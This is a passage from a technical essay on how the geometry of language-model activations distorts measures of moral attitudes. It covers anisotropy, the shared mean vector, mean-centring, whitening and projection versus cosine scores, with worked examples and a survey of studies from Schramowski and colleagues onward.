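# How the geometry of activations distorts readings of moral attitudes in language models

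## How a moral attitude is read from activations

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, have found that many properties of a text each correspond to its position along a line through the space of activations. Some of them look for a line that runs from bad conduct to good conduct, or from neutral subjects to moral ones, and treat a text's position on it as a measure of the model's moral attitude.

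Researchers measure activations because a model's answers are an uncertain guide to its moral attitudes. A model can produce approved phrases about fairness just because its training text is full of them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, call this "moral mimicry" and look for more reliable evidence inside 14 models. Such internal measurements seem to show what lies behind the answers, but they have their own errors, most of which have more to do with the geometry of activations than with ethics.

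### What the model computes

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table learned in training. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and its number of entries, *d*, stays the same throughout. In the small open model OLMo-2 1B, *d* is 2,048, and in Llama-3.3-70B it is 8,192.

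Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, never from later ones. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update, give or take notation, as

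$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation of one token after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

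The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the subtraction.

Multiplying by $W_U$ takes the dot product of the activation with each row of the matrix, so the score for "wrong" as the next word is the activation's dot product with the row for "wrong". Researchers compute moral scores in the same way, by taking the dot product of an activation with a moral direction they have constructed. However, the model normalises the activation before multiplying by $W_U$, whereas researchers often use the activation without normalising it.

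Every token has its own activation at every layer, so a text of 20 tokens in a model of 32 layers yields 640 vectors. The researcher has to choose a layer and then reduce its 20 vectors to one. Yu and colleagues keep the last token's vector. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. The last token is also the natural choice when the prompt stops just before a verdict, since the model computes its answer from there. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to longer output, using the final token of each of four reasoning steps. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, instead averages over all the tokens of a sentence. Averaging suits self-contained statements and has long been common with models such as BERT,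 an older design whose tokens attend in both directions.

Reading the last token's activation and averaging over all tokens both have drawbacks. The last token of a forum post may be a full stop, and the model also uses its activation to predict what follows. An average gives early tokens full weight, but in a decoder their activations can't reflect later words, including the word that makes the text a moral one. In "She found the wallet and kept it", no activation before "kept" can reflect the offence.

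### Three recipes for a direction, two for a score

Suppose a researcher has one activation $h_i$ for each of a set of texts, all from the same layer. Group $A$ might describe good conduct and group $B$ bad conduct, or $A$ might be moral and $B$ neutral. The simplest recipe, the difference in means, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j, \qquad v = \frac{v_{\text{raw}}}{\lVert v_{\text{raw}} \rVert}$$

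Yu and colleagues build their directions this way, putting scenarios about one kind of moral concern in $A$ and scenarios about the other kinds, or about social conventions, in $B$.

A second recipe needs no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(w^\top (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the set. Nothing in this formula mentions morality. The first component is a moral direction only if moral difference happens to be the largest difference among the chosen texts, which puts a great deal of weight on how the researcher chose them. The sign is arbitrary too, so someone has to look at the result and decide which end is "good".

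The third recipe trains a linear probe, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text belongs to group $A$, and takes its weight vector as the direction:

$$P(A \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Researchers prefer linear probes to more flexible classifiers because a flexible one may learn a distinction that the activations did not hold in usable form. Even a linear probe, though, can reach high accuracy with a direction that depends on the particular sentences it was trained on. Reblitz-Richardson trains each probe, which has 2,049 adjustable numbers, on only 64 sentences, so many different weight vectors can separate the groups. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson retrains each probe on 200 resampled versions of its data and counts the direction as stable if the new directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with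 the original.

The recipes can give different directions, even on the same texts. If both groups scatter around their averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ with the same bell-shaped spread, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then the best linear probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$. These weights point along the difference in means if the scatter is equal in all directions. Otherwise, the probe gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while the difference in means makes no such correction.

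With a direction in hand, the researcher can score a new text. The projection score is the dot product of its activation with the unit-length direction, and cosine similarity divides that by the length of the activation:

$$s(h) = v^\top h, \qquad \cos(v, h) = \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose a toy activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the direction is $v = (1, 0)$. The projection score is 3. The length of $h$ is 5, so the cosine is 0.6. If the activation doubles to $(6, 8)$, the projection doubles to 6 but the cosine stays at 0.6. The projection depends on both the activation's length and its angle to $v$, while the cosine depends only on the angle. Papers also use the cosine to compare two directions with each other, as Reblitz-Richardson does with probes for care, fairness and other moral concerns.

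### The first moral directions

The first studies of this kind date from 2019 to 2024 and tested models much less advanced than current ones. Most of them used sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that a model produces to represent a whole sentence.

The earliest method in this line, the Moral Choice Machine of Jentzsch and colleagues (2019), embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?" along with an affirmative and a negative answer. It did not yet use a direction, and its score was the question's cosine similarity to the affirmative answer minus its similarity to the negative one, averaged over ten phrasings. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the original sentence encoder with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT further trained on sentence pairs. With the new encoder, the correlation between the scores of pleasant and unpleasant verbs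 and an independent measure of word association rose from 0.73 to 0.88.

The paper's appendix reports that, with the older encoder, the 50 verbs on the pleasant list had an average score of −0.001 and the 50 on the unpleasant list −0.037. The ordering was right, but the average "do" still fell on the "don't" side of zero. The position of zero on such a scale depends on how the score is calculated, so a score of zero need not mean moral neutrality.

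The same paper then introduced the moral direction. It put some 65 verbs and short phrases, from "smile" and "thank" to "torture" and "divorce", into question templates, averaged the embeddings for each, and ran PCA. The first component ran from "welcome" and "smile" at one end to "kill" and "murder" at the other. (The raw numbers had the sign reversed, so "welcome" scored −7.9.) Most new phrases got sensible scores. "Become a good parent" came out as good, "kill people" as bad, and "kill time" as good. But "eat meat" came out as bad, and so did travelling to Germany, while travelling to the United States did not. The paper suggested that historical material in Wikipedia may be the cause. If so, the direction had picked up which words appear together in text, which is hard to read as a moral attitude to tourism.

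*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) extended this work; the 2022 version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Twenty-nine students answered 117 yes-or-no questions about actions with and without context, and the study added a larger online survey. BERT's scores correlated with people's answers at $r = 0.78$. The first principal component explained 25.64% of the variance in the verb embeddings, which is well short of the majority the paper describes. The figure does support the claim that one component stood out, since the older encoder's first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86%.

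*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with several of the same authors, applied the method to ordinary BERT-type models by averaging their token activations. For English, the correlation with the survey answers was −0.13 in a monolingual model and −0.30 in XLM-R, a multilingual one, while sentence-tuned models gave 0.79 and 0.85. Results for the ordinary models varied, however. A Chinese model reached 0.70, and multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English but −0.18 in German. Extra training on sentence pairs may have added moral information, or it may have removed larger sources of variation that hid information already present. The correlations fit either explanation. If the second is right, the geometry of the raw activations caused the poor results.

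Freire and colleagues studied judgments of pleasantness rather than of right and wrong. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark of short everyday scenarios with human judgments. Each item pairs two scenarios, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums, and the task is to pick the more pleasant. The researchers took a vector for each scenario, standardised the vectors and ran PCA. They used the human labels only at the end, to decide which end of a component meant "pleasant" and where to put the threshold. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), the first account of this work, reports that a single component from an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, reached 73.7% accuracy. Chance is 50%, and a BERT model fully trained on the task reached 74.6%.

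That is a striking result for one direction out of 1,536, but the label-free part of the method still depends on how the dataset was built. Its pairs were made to differ in pleasantness and little else, so pleasantness had a good chance of being the largest source of variation. In the later paper, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) list the choice of dataset among the method's forms of supervision. The 2023 post attributes its best figure to PCA on differences between paired scenarios and gives 68.4% as the best result for single scenarios, whereas the 2024 paper reports 73.9% for single scenarios with no added prompt.

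In *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, Fitz (2023) built a fairness direction by hand from embeddings of ten phrases. For example, "It was beneficial" counted positively and "was sent to prison and punished" negatively. Fitz then divided sentences into overlapping bands by their projection onto this direction, clustered the sentences within each band, and found that fair and unfair sentences fell into two largely separate regions. Fitz concludes from this that the model understands fairness. However, the procedure itself produces some of this separation, because it links only clusters that share sentences, and clusters at opposite ends of the projection never share any.

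### What a high score might mean

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example phrase "Stealing medicine for a dying child". If the phrase's activation lies far along a moral direction, that could be because the text is about morality. A sermon and a confession would both score high for the same reason. Reblitz-Richardson, whose earlier work trained probes to distinguish moral from non-moral text, calls this kind of detection a low bar.

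The score might instead follow how people judge the act. Whatever its own tendencies, a model that predicts human writing needs some record of which acts draw blame, because it could not otherwise continue a courtroom scene or an angry forum thread. The correlations with survey answers are evidence that the score follows people's judgments. Schramowski and colleagues claim only that the scores reflect the views of the unknown people who wrote the training text, not that they show what is actually right.

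Finally, the score might show that the model itself tends to approve or condemn the theft in its own verdicts, or to help with it or refuse, and does so steadily when the wording changes. This is the ordinary sense of "attitude". It differs from knowledge of other people's judgments, since a historian of duelling can say exactly which insults obliged a gentleman to fight and still think the practice barbaric. It also differs from a stable internal representation of moral concepts, since a model could represent those concepts very well and lean in any direction, or in none. Liga and colleagues found roughly this kind of gap. Information about which sort of norm was at stake was readable in every model, but in the eight where they removed the direction carrying it, moral verdicts weakened by only a few per cent.

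The texts used to define a direction limit which of these readings it can support. A direction that separates moral sentences from neutral ones detects topic. One that separates praised acts from condemned acts can reflect human judgment, along with anything else that differs between the two lists. To show that a direction reflects the model's own leaning, researchers need evidence from the model's behaviour. They can use that behaviour to label the texts, or test whether changing the activations affects it. The early studies relied on human labels or on verbs that the researchers had picked.

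A moral direction can be used to filter text whether or not the model it comes from has moral attitudes of its own, because the filter only has to be right about the text. Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction to screen the output of a different model, GPT-2, dropping candidate words that pushed a sentence toward the bad end of the direction. The share of test prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%.

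### The inference in five premises

To get from a score to an attitude of the model, one has to assume a good deal more:

1. The model encodes moral content linearly, so that a difference in that content is a step along some fixed direction in activation space.
2. The direction that the researcher computed isolates this content, and does not stand for sentiment, violence or the word "morally".
3. The score moves only with the content along that direction, and not with other features of the activations.
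4. The layer from which the researcher took the activations carries the content.
5. The score reflects an attitude of the model, and not only the topic of the text or the opinions of those who wrote about it.

If all five assumptions hold, a higher score for one act than for another shows that the model is more favourable to it. The first assumption applies the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store high-level concepts as directions. A successful probe supports this assumption only in part, because it shows that a flat boundary separates two groups of texts, but not that mild and grave wrongs lie in order of severity along that direction. The fifth assumption differs in kind from the others, because a score can satisfy the first four and measure very well what a text is about, without measuring the model's attitude to it.

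The second and third are easy to run together, and a little algebra keeps them apart. Write an activation as

$$h = \mu + a\,u + r$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over all texts at that layer, $u$ is the true moral direction with length one (supposing there is one), $a$ is the position of this text along it, relative to the average, and $r$ is everything else. The projection score then splits into three terms:

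$$v^\top h = v^\top \mu + a\,(v^\top u) + v^\top r$$

Premise 2 requires $v^\top u$ to be close to 1, meaning that the computed direction nearly coincides with the true one. Premise 3 requires the other two terms, $v^\top \mu$ and $v^\top r$, not to disturb the reading. The term $v^\top r$ can differ from text to text for many reasons, such as a few oversized coordinates or the frequency of the words. The term $v^\top \mu$ is the same for every text at a given layer, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one projection score from another. It does not cancel in a single score or in a cosine, where $\mu$ affects both the dot product and the length that the formula divides by.

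## Anisotropy and the mean vector that all activations share

The average activation $\mu$ would do little harm if it were short. In most language models that researchers have measured, it is long, often several times the typical distance from an activation to the average, so the activations of unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. They usually measure it as the average cosine similarity of random pairs of activations from one layer:

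$$\bar c = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(h(x), h(y))\big]$$

If activations pointed evenly in all directions, $\bar c$ would be 0, and if they all pointed the same way it would be 1. Since $x$ and $y$ are independent draws, the average of the dot products equals the dot product of the averages:

$$\bar c = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}\right] \right\rVert^2$$

One could therefore get the same number by scaling every activation to length one, averaging the results and squaring the length of that average. The measure depends only on the shared direction, not on how the activations scatter around it.

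### From GPT-2 to current models

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled 1,000 random word activations from each layer of three older models. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity before interpreting it.

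Newer models are at least as anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models from five families, using 5,000 random pairs per layer. The average cosine passed 0.85 at middle depth in all of them, though one model also had a dip to 0.57. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and two older families, it rose quickly in the first layers, reached a long plateau and dropped sharply in the last two layers, where GPT-2 had peaked. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports yet another profile for Llama models, with a jump at the second layer, a stable middle and a second rise towards the end. The 21 models include neither Gemma nor OLMo, and profiles vary too much between families to guess theirs reliably.

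Two other studies measured vectors for whole texts. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) averaged activations over all of a program's tokens. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) used the last token's activation from several general models.

| Model | Vector | Average cosine of random pairs | Source |
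|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 2–8 | one word | about 0.6 | Ethayarajh |
| Qwen3-8B | one activation | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | one activation | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-7B | average over a program | 0.74–0.97, by layer | Diera and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | average over a program | 0.84–0.95, by layer | Diera and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | last token of a text | 0.57 | Parupudi |
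| Mistral-7B | last token of a text | 0.47 | Parupudi |

The lower figures at the bottom may have as much to do with the choice of token, layer and texts as with the models.

Diera and colleagues also report the ratio of the mean activation's length to the average length of an activation. If all activations had the same length, the square of this ratio would equal $\bar c$. In CodeLlama the ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers. Squaring these values gives 0.72 and 0.98, close to the measured cosines of 0.74 and 0.97. The match is about as close for Qwen2.5-Coder. The length of the mean therefore accounts for nearly all of the measured anisotropy in these models.

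Some researchers object that average cosine is the wrong measure of isotropy, which they think should mean that variance is spread evenly over all directions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compares the cosine with IsoScore, which is computed from the covariance matrix and is unaffected by the mean. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In Parupudi's data, the sentence encoder multilingual-E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B (0.71 against 0.57), yet it spreads its variance far more evenly, with an IsoScore of 0.116 against 0.002. The two problems affect a moral score separately, a long mean through the term $v^\top\mu$ and uneven variance through $v^\top r$.

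### What the mean does to a score

A text's activation is $h = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\delta$ is the text's deviation from it, so its projection score is $v^\top\mu + v^\top\delta$. The constant $v^\top\mu$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking of the texts, the gaps between their scores or any correlation with human ratings. But the shift makes the zero point meaningless, so a positive score does not show approval, and a score of 2 is not twice as favourable as a score of 1.

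Take a two-dimensional example with mean $\mu = (10, 0)$ and direction $v = (0.1, 0.995)$. Suppose the researcher built $v$ from other texts, in which the kind ones happened to lie slightly further along the first axis. A kind sentence has deviation $(0, 1)$ and a cruel one $(0, -1)$, so their activations are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The raw scores are

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.995 \times 1 = 1.995, \qquad 0.1 \times 10 - 0.995 \times 1 = 0.005$$

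Neither score is negative. A researcher who took zero as neutral would conclude that the model is indifferent to cruelty. The cosine between the two sentences' activations is $99/101 \approx 0.98$, although their deviations from $\mu$ are exact opposites. Subtracting $\mu$ from both activations (mean-centring) changes the scores to 0.995 and −0.995.

The example may look contrived, but it is about as anisotropic as Qwen3-8B. To see this, let the mean have length $m$, and let every deviation have length $\rho$ and be perpendicular to the mean. If $\theta$ is the angle between two deviations, the cosine of the two activations is

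$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{m^2 + \rho^2\cos\theta}{m^2 + \rho^2} = \bar c + (1 - \bar c)\cos\theta, \qquad \bar c = \frac{m^2}{m^2+\rho^2}$$

When $m = 10$ and $\rho = 1$, $\bar c$ is 0.99, and the cosine between any two texts' activations falls between 0.98 and 1, however similar or different the texts are.

The mean shifts the projection scores along most directions, not just an unlucky choice of $v$. For a direction chosen at random, the typical size of $v^\top\mu$ is $m/\sqrt{d}$ and the typical size of $v^\top\delta$ is $\rho/\sqrt{d}$, so the shift is typically $m/\rho$ times the spread. That ratio is about 10 when $\bar c$ is 0.99, and along most random directions nearly all texts get scores of the same sign. When $\bar c$ is 0.57, the ratio is only a little above 1. The shift should be smaller relative to the spread along a moral direction than along a random one, since researchers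 choose moral directions so that texts differ along them, but none of the usual methods ensures that the direction is perpendicular to the mean.

The cosine between a text's activation and the direction is less reliable than the projection, because the mean can change even how texts rank. In the example, another sentence with deviation $(-4, 0.7)$ would have a projection score of 1.30, well below the kind sentence's 1.995. But its activation, $(6, 0.7)$, is much shorter than the kind sentence's, so its cosine with $v$ is slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.20, and it ranks as the kinder of the two.

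The mean does cancel when a researcher builds a direction by difference in means, since both group averages contain it:

$$(\mu + \bar\delta_A) - (\mu + \bar\delta_B) = \bar\delta_A - \bar\delta_B$$

Subtracting one activation from another cancels the shared mean $\mu$. A forum post on GPT-2, *understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, suggests that this is an important part of why steering works better with the difference between two activations than with a single one, though its author had not tested the idea systematically. The subtraction removes $\mu$ only from the direction, so the projection of a single text's raw activation onto that direction still includes a contribution from $\mu$. A similar problem can arise with linear probes. A probe computes $w^\top h + b$, and training adjusts the intercept $b$ to offset $w^\top\mu$. If a researcher keeps $w$ but drops $b$, the scores lose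 the zero point learned in training.

Hämmerl and colleagues left unexplained why moral scores from sentence-tuned models agreed with survey answers while those from several ordinary models did not. The shared mean can't explain the difference, because it adds the same constant to all of a model's scores, which doesn't change their correlation with the survey answers. Many sentence-tuned models do have a very small shared mean. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.02 in the sentence-tuned model all-MiniLM-L6 and 0.95 in RoBERTa, an ordinary BERT-type model. But if geometry distorted the ordinary models' results, it must have done so through the scatter around the mean, which determines the first principal component.

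### Why activations share a mean

Researchers disagree about where the mean comes from. One account starts with rare tokens. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, trace it to papers by Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). In its simplest form, a training step changes the unembedding row $w_k$ of token $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h$$

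where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_k$ is the probability the model gave the token, and $y_k$ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if not. A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly every step moves its row away from the current activation. The rows of rare tokens drift together, and training pushes the activations the other way. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the average leaves the vectors almost perfectly isotropic. This confirms that they had drifted together, but it would be equally true if something other than rare tokens had moved them.

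Godey and colleagues looked for anisotropy in models where rare tokens could not easily explain it. Models that read and write single characters or bytes were, if anything, more anisotropic than ordinary ones. All the speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four image transformers were clearly anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional image networks were not. They argue that the cause is self-attention, which gives each token a query and a key and weights tokens by the dot products between them. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block, the attention weights became more concentrated on a few tokens. In training runs of BERT, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line as attention became more concentrated.

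The evidence from other kinds of data is a good argument against rare tokens as the only cause, but the case for attention as a cause is weaker. The untrained block shows that a shared vector sharpens attention, but not that a need for sharp attention produces the vector. The other two image transformers, ViT and MiT, had little anisotropy even though they also use self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model with no attention. The comparison is loose because those states are the model's running memory and not a residual stream, but attention is evidently not necessary for extreme anisotropy.

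Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and that training tunes their final layer normalisation to make them so. These models show that anisotropy is avoidable in transformers. Moral scores read from a middle layer may still be affected, however, because the final normalisation could remove a mean that is still present in earlier layers.

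Other proposed explanations concern training more generally. Holmström and colleagues mention evidence that Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm, contributes, and suggest training with a modified version as a clean test. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe activations as lying near a curved surface. They argue that frequent words cluster so tightly that the surface looks almost flat, and that training mostly amplifies directions along it. In both older and newer types of model, the largest training updates were disproportionately in these directions. This helps explain why variance concentrates in a few directions, but it is less clear whether it explains why the mean vector is long.

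No single cause fits all of this, and several may act together. Anisotropy is also not obviously a fault in the model. In Holmström and colleagues' tests, the two model families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic. Holmström and colleagues cite *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023), which found that making activations less isotropic during further training can improve performance. But anisotropy does distort measurements that treat zero or a cosine as having an absolute meaning.

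### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centring replaces $h$ with $h - \hat\mu$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average over a reference corpus at the same layer. This restores a usable zero and spreads the cosines out again, but both now depend on the corpus. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the corpus holds three cruel sentences for every kind one, so its mean is $(10, -0.5)$. The kind sentence now scores 1.49 and the cruel one −0.50. A sentence with no moral content, at $(10, 0)$, scores 0.50 and looks mildly kind. The gap between kind and cruel is still 1.99, but the zero has moved to the corpus's moral average.

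A corpus of the wrong genre distorts cosines more. If its mean is $(8, 0)$, the centred sentences are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and their cosine is 0.6, where the correct mean would give −1. A very small corpus causes the opposite error. Two texts centred on their own average always have a cosine of exactly −1, even if both describe acts of kindness.

Diera and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the code when they compared programming languages with one another, and the mean of code and English together when they compared code with English descriptions. That is reasonable, but the same program has a different centred vector in each comparison, so similarities from the two analyses are not on a common scale. Centring also did not remove everything irrelevant, since a programming language's similarity to English still correlated with the average length of its programs, with a rank correlation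 as high as 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. A reference corpus for moral sentences should therefore match them in length and genre, and its activations should come from the same layer and be averaged in the same way. A cautious researcher would repeat the analysis with a second corpus.

How much centring changes a result depends on the measure. Holmström and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, the extent to which an activation's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Centring changed this score by at most 0.010 for single tokens but by up to 0.127 for averages over whole sentences, with the largest changes in the most anisotropic models. Averaging over tokens leaves the shared mean at full length, while the tokens' deviations from it partly cancel. If the deviations were independent, averaging 20 tokens would shrink them by a factor of about 4.5. Reblitz-Richardson's sentence averages are subject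 to the same effect, at least where the result depends on a cosine or a zero point.

Centring can also remove a model's overall lean towards one verdict. Suppose a model leans towards "wrong" for almost any act. In the final layer, after normalisation, part of that lean is the dot product of $\mu$ with the difference between the unembedding rows for "wrong" and "right". This adds the same amount to the log-odds of "wrong" against "right" for every text, and subtracting the mean removes it. Centred scores can rank acts within one model, but they can't show that one model is harsher overall than another. That comparison needs a zero point set by the model's behaviour, such as the score at which it gives the two verdicts equal probability.

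### Whitening and the causal inner product

Centring activations does not even out their variance across directions. Holmström and colleagues studied the Qwen3 models and SmolLM3 at the layer where one of their measures suggested the most mixing of languages. Two principal components held 98% of the variance there, even though PCA had already subtracted the mean. A few oversized coordinates often cause such concentration. A probe using only those two components could not identify a text's language, while a probe using everything else was right 96 to 99% of the time. Moral content could be hidden in the same way, since cosines between centred activations would mostly reflect the two large components.

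Whitening is the most thorough remedy. It subtracts the mean and then rescales the space so that the reference texts vary equally in every direction, with no correlations between coordinates:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations. (Standardisation does the same for each coordinate separately and ignores the correlations.) A difference in means computed after whitening gives the same score, up to a constant, as the ideal linear probe with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, so a well-trained probe has in effect whitened the activations already.

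However, whitening treats all variation as equally important. If texts vary by 10 units along a direction that tracks subject matter and by 0.1 along one that is mostly noise, both vary by 1 unit after whitening, so the noise counts as much as the subject matter. Inverting the estimate of $\Sigma$ also requires more texts than the activation has coordinates. With 64 sentences and 2,048 coordinates, a researcher would first have to add artificial variance to every direction, and the result would depend on how much they added.

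A milder remedy is to remove only the largest components. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes the original version, which Mu and Viswanath proposed for word vectors in 2018, arguing that these components encode word frequency more than meaning. Parupudi tested the idea on 19 encoders by checking how well cosines matched human labels for pairs of sentences. In the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, removing the top ten components raised the average rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions changed little. In the other ten encoders, removing the top components lowered the average by 0.014, because those components carried real information. Removing components could also erase a moral direction entirely. Schramowski and colleagues' direction was the first principal component of their verbs, so removing that set's top component would have removed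 the direction itself. The components to remove should therefore come from general text.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) start from a different worry in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A model's predictions depend only on dot products between the final activation $h$ and the unembedding rows $w_k$. Replace every row with $Mw_k$ and every activation with $M^{-\top}h$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and all the predictions stay the same. The angle between two activations does not. Nothing in the model's output, then, makes the ordinary cosine the right one. Their causal inner product takes its geometry from the vocabulary:

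$$\langle w, w' \rangle_C = w^\top C^{-1} w'$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with every token counted equally. They chose it so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, come out perpendicular.

The matching product for two activations is $h^\top C h'$. A moral direction $v$ built by subtracting activations is also a vector in activation space, so by this argument its score for a text should be $v^\top C h$ rather than $v^\top h$. If the direction is instead the difference between two unembedding rows, such as those for "right" and "wrong", the ordinary dot product is correct.

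The repair changes angles but doesn't correct the zero point, because every score still includes the constant $v^\top C\mu$. It can also let oddities of the vocabulary distort a moral score, since $C$ gives a rare word fragment as much weight as a common word. The argument for the repair is about the activation that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix, so applying $C$ in a middle layer, where most moral probes are used, assumes that the output geometry holds there too.

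### Projections in place of cosines

Some researchers respond to anisotropy by giving up cosines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*. The older Word Embedding Association Test compares the cosines between words for social groups and lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and used its weight vector as a direction. They then gave four models phrases that describe a person by 12 attributes, such as age, race and religion, and projected the activation of the word "person" onto that direction. In a separate check on single words, the projections correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.75 to 0.87.

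The formula they describe is the plain dot product $E \cdot v$, with neither centring nor the classifier's intercept, so a single score has no meaningful zero. This does not affect their results, because adding a constant to every score changes neither of their two measures. Global-VF is the variance of the scores over all the phrases. Local-VF is the difference between the average scores of two groups, such as young and old, divided by the standard deviation.

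But the subtraction is what removes the mean here, and the older test also subtracts. Its effect size has the same form as Local-VF, with a difference of cosines in place of the projection. In the idealised case where each cosine is $\bar c + (1-\bar c)\cos\theta$, the subtraction removes $\bar c$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $(1-\bar c)$. Real activations differ in length and are not perpendicular to the mean, so projection has some advantage. Uneven scatter is the more serious problem with cosines, though, and a projection avoids it only to the extent that the classifier has learned to discount the noisy directions, which is hard to learn from fifty words when the weight vector has thousands of entries.

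Projection also makes the measurement depend on vector length again. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to judge a phrase, then told it to reconsider without stereotypes and repeated the phrase. On average, Global-VF fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, which they interpret as a reduction in bias. Since Global-VF is a variance, it would also fall by 73% if all the deviations shrank to about half their length, perhaps because the second "person" comes after a long stretch of identical text. By Local-VF, which uniform shrinkage doesn't affect, bias fell in only 53% of cases in Llama-3.1 and 70% in Qwen2.5, and it grew for some groups.

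The instruction did change the models' answers. Llama-3-8B moved to a neutral verdict for 86.5% of the phrases containing "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those containing "homosexual", which fits the uneven Local-VF results better than a general fall in bias. Measuring the same variance along a few hundred random directions would help in interpreting the drop in Global-VF. If the variance fell by about 73% there too, the drop would have little to do with pleasantness.

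## Outlier dimensions that dominate the score

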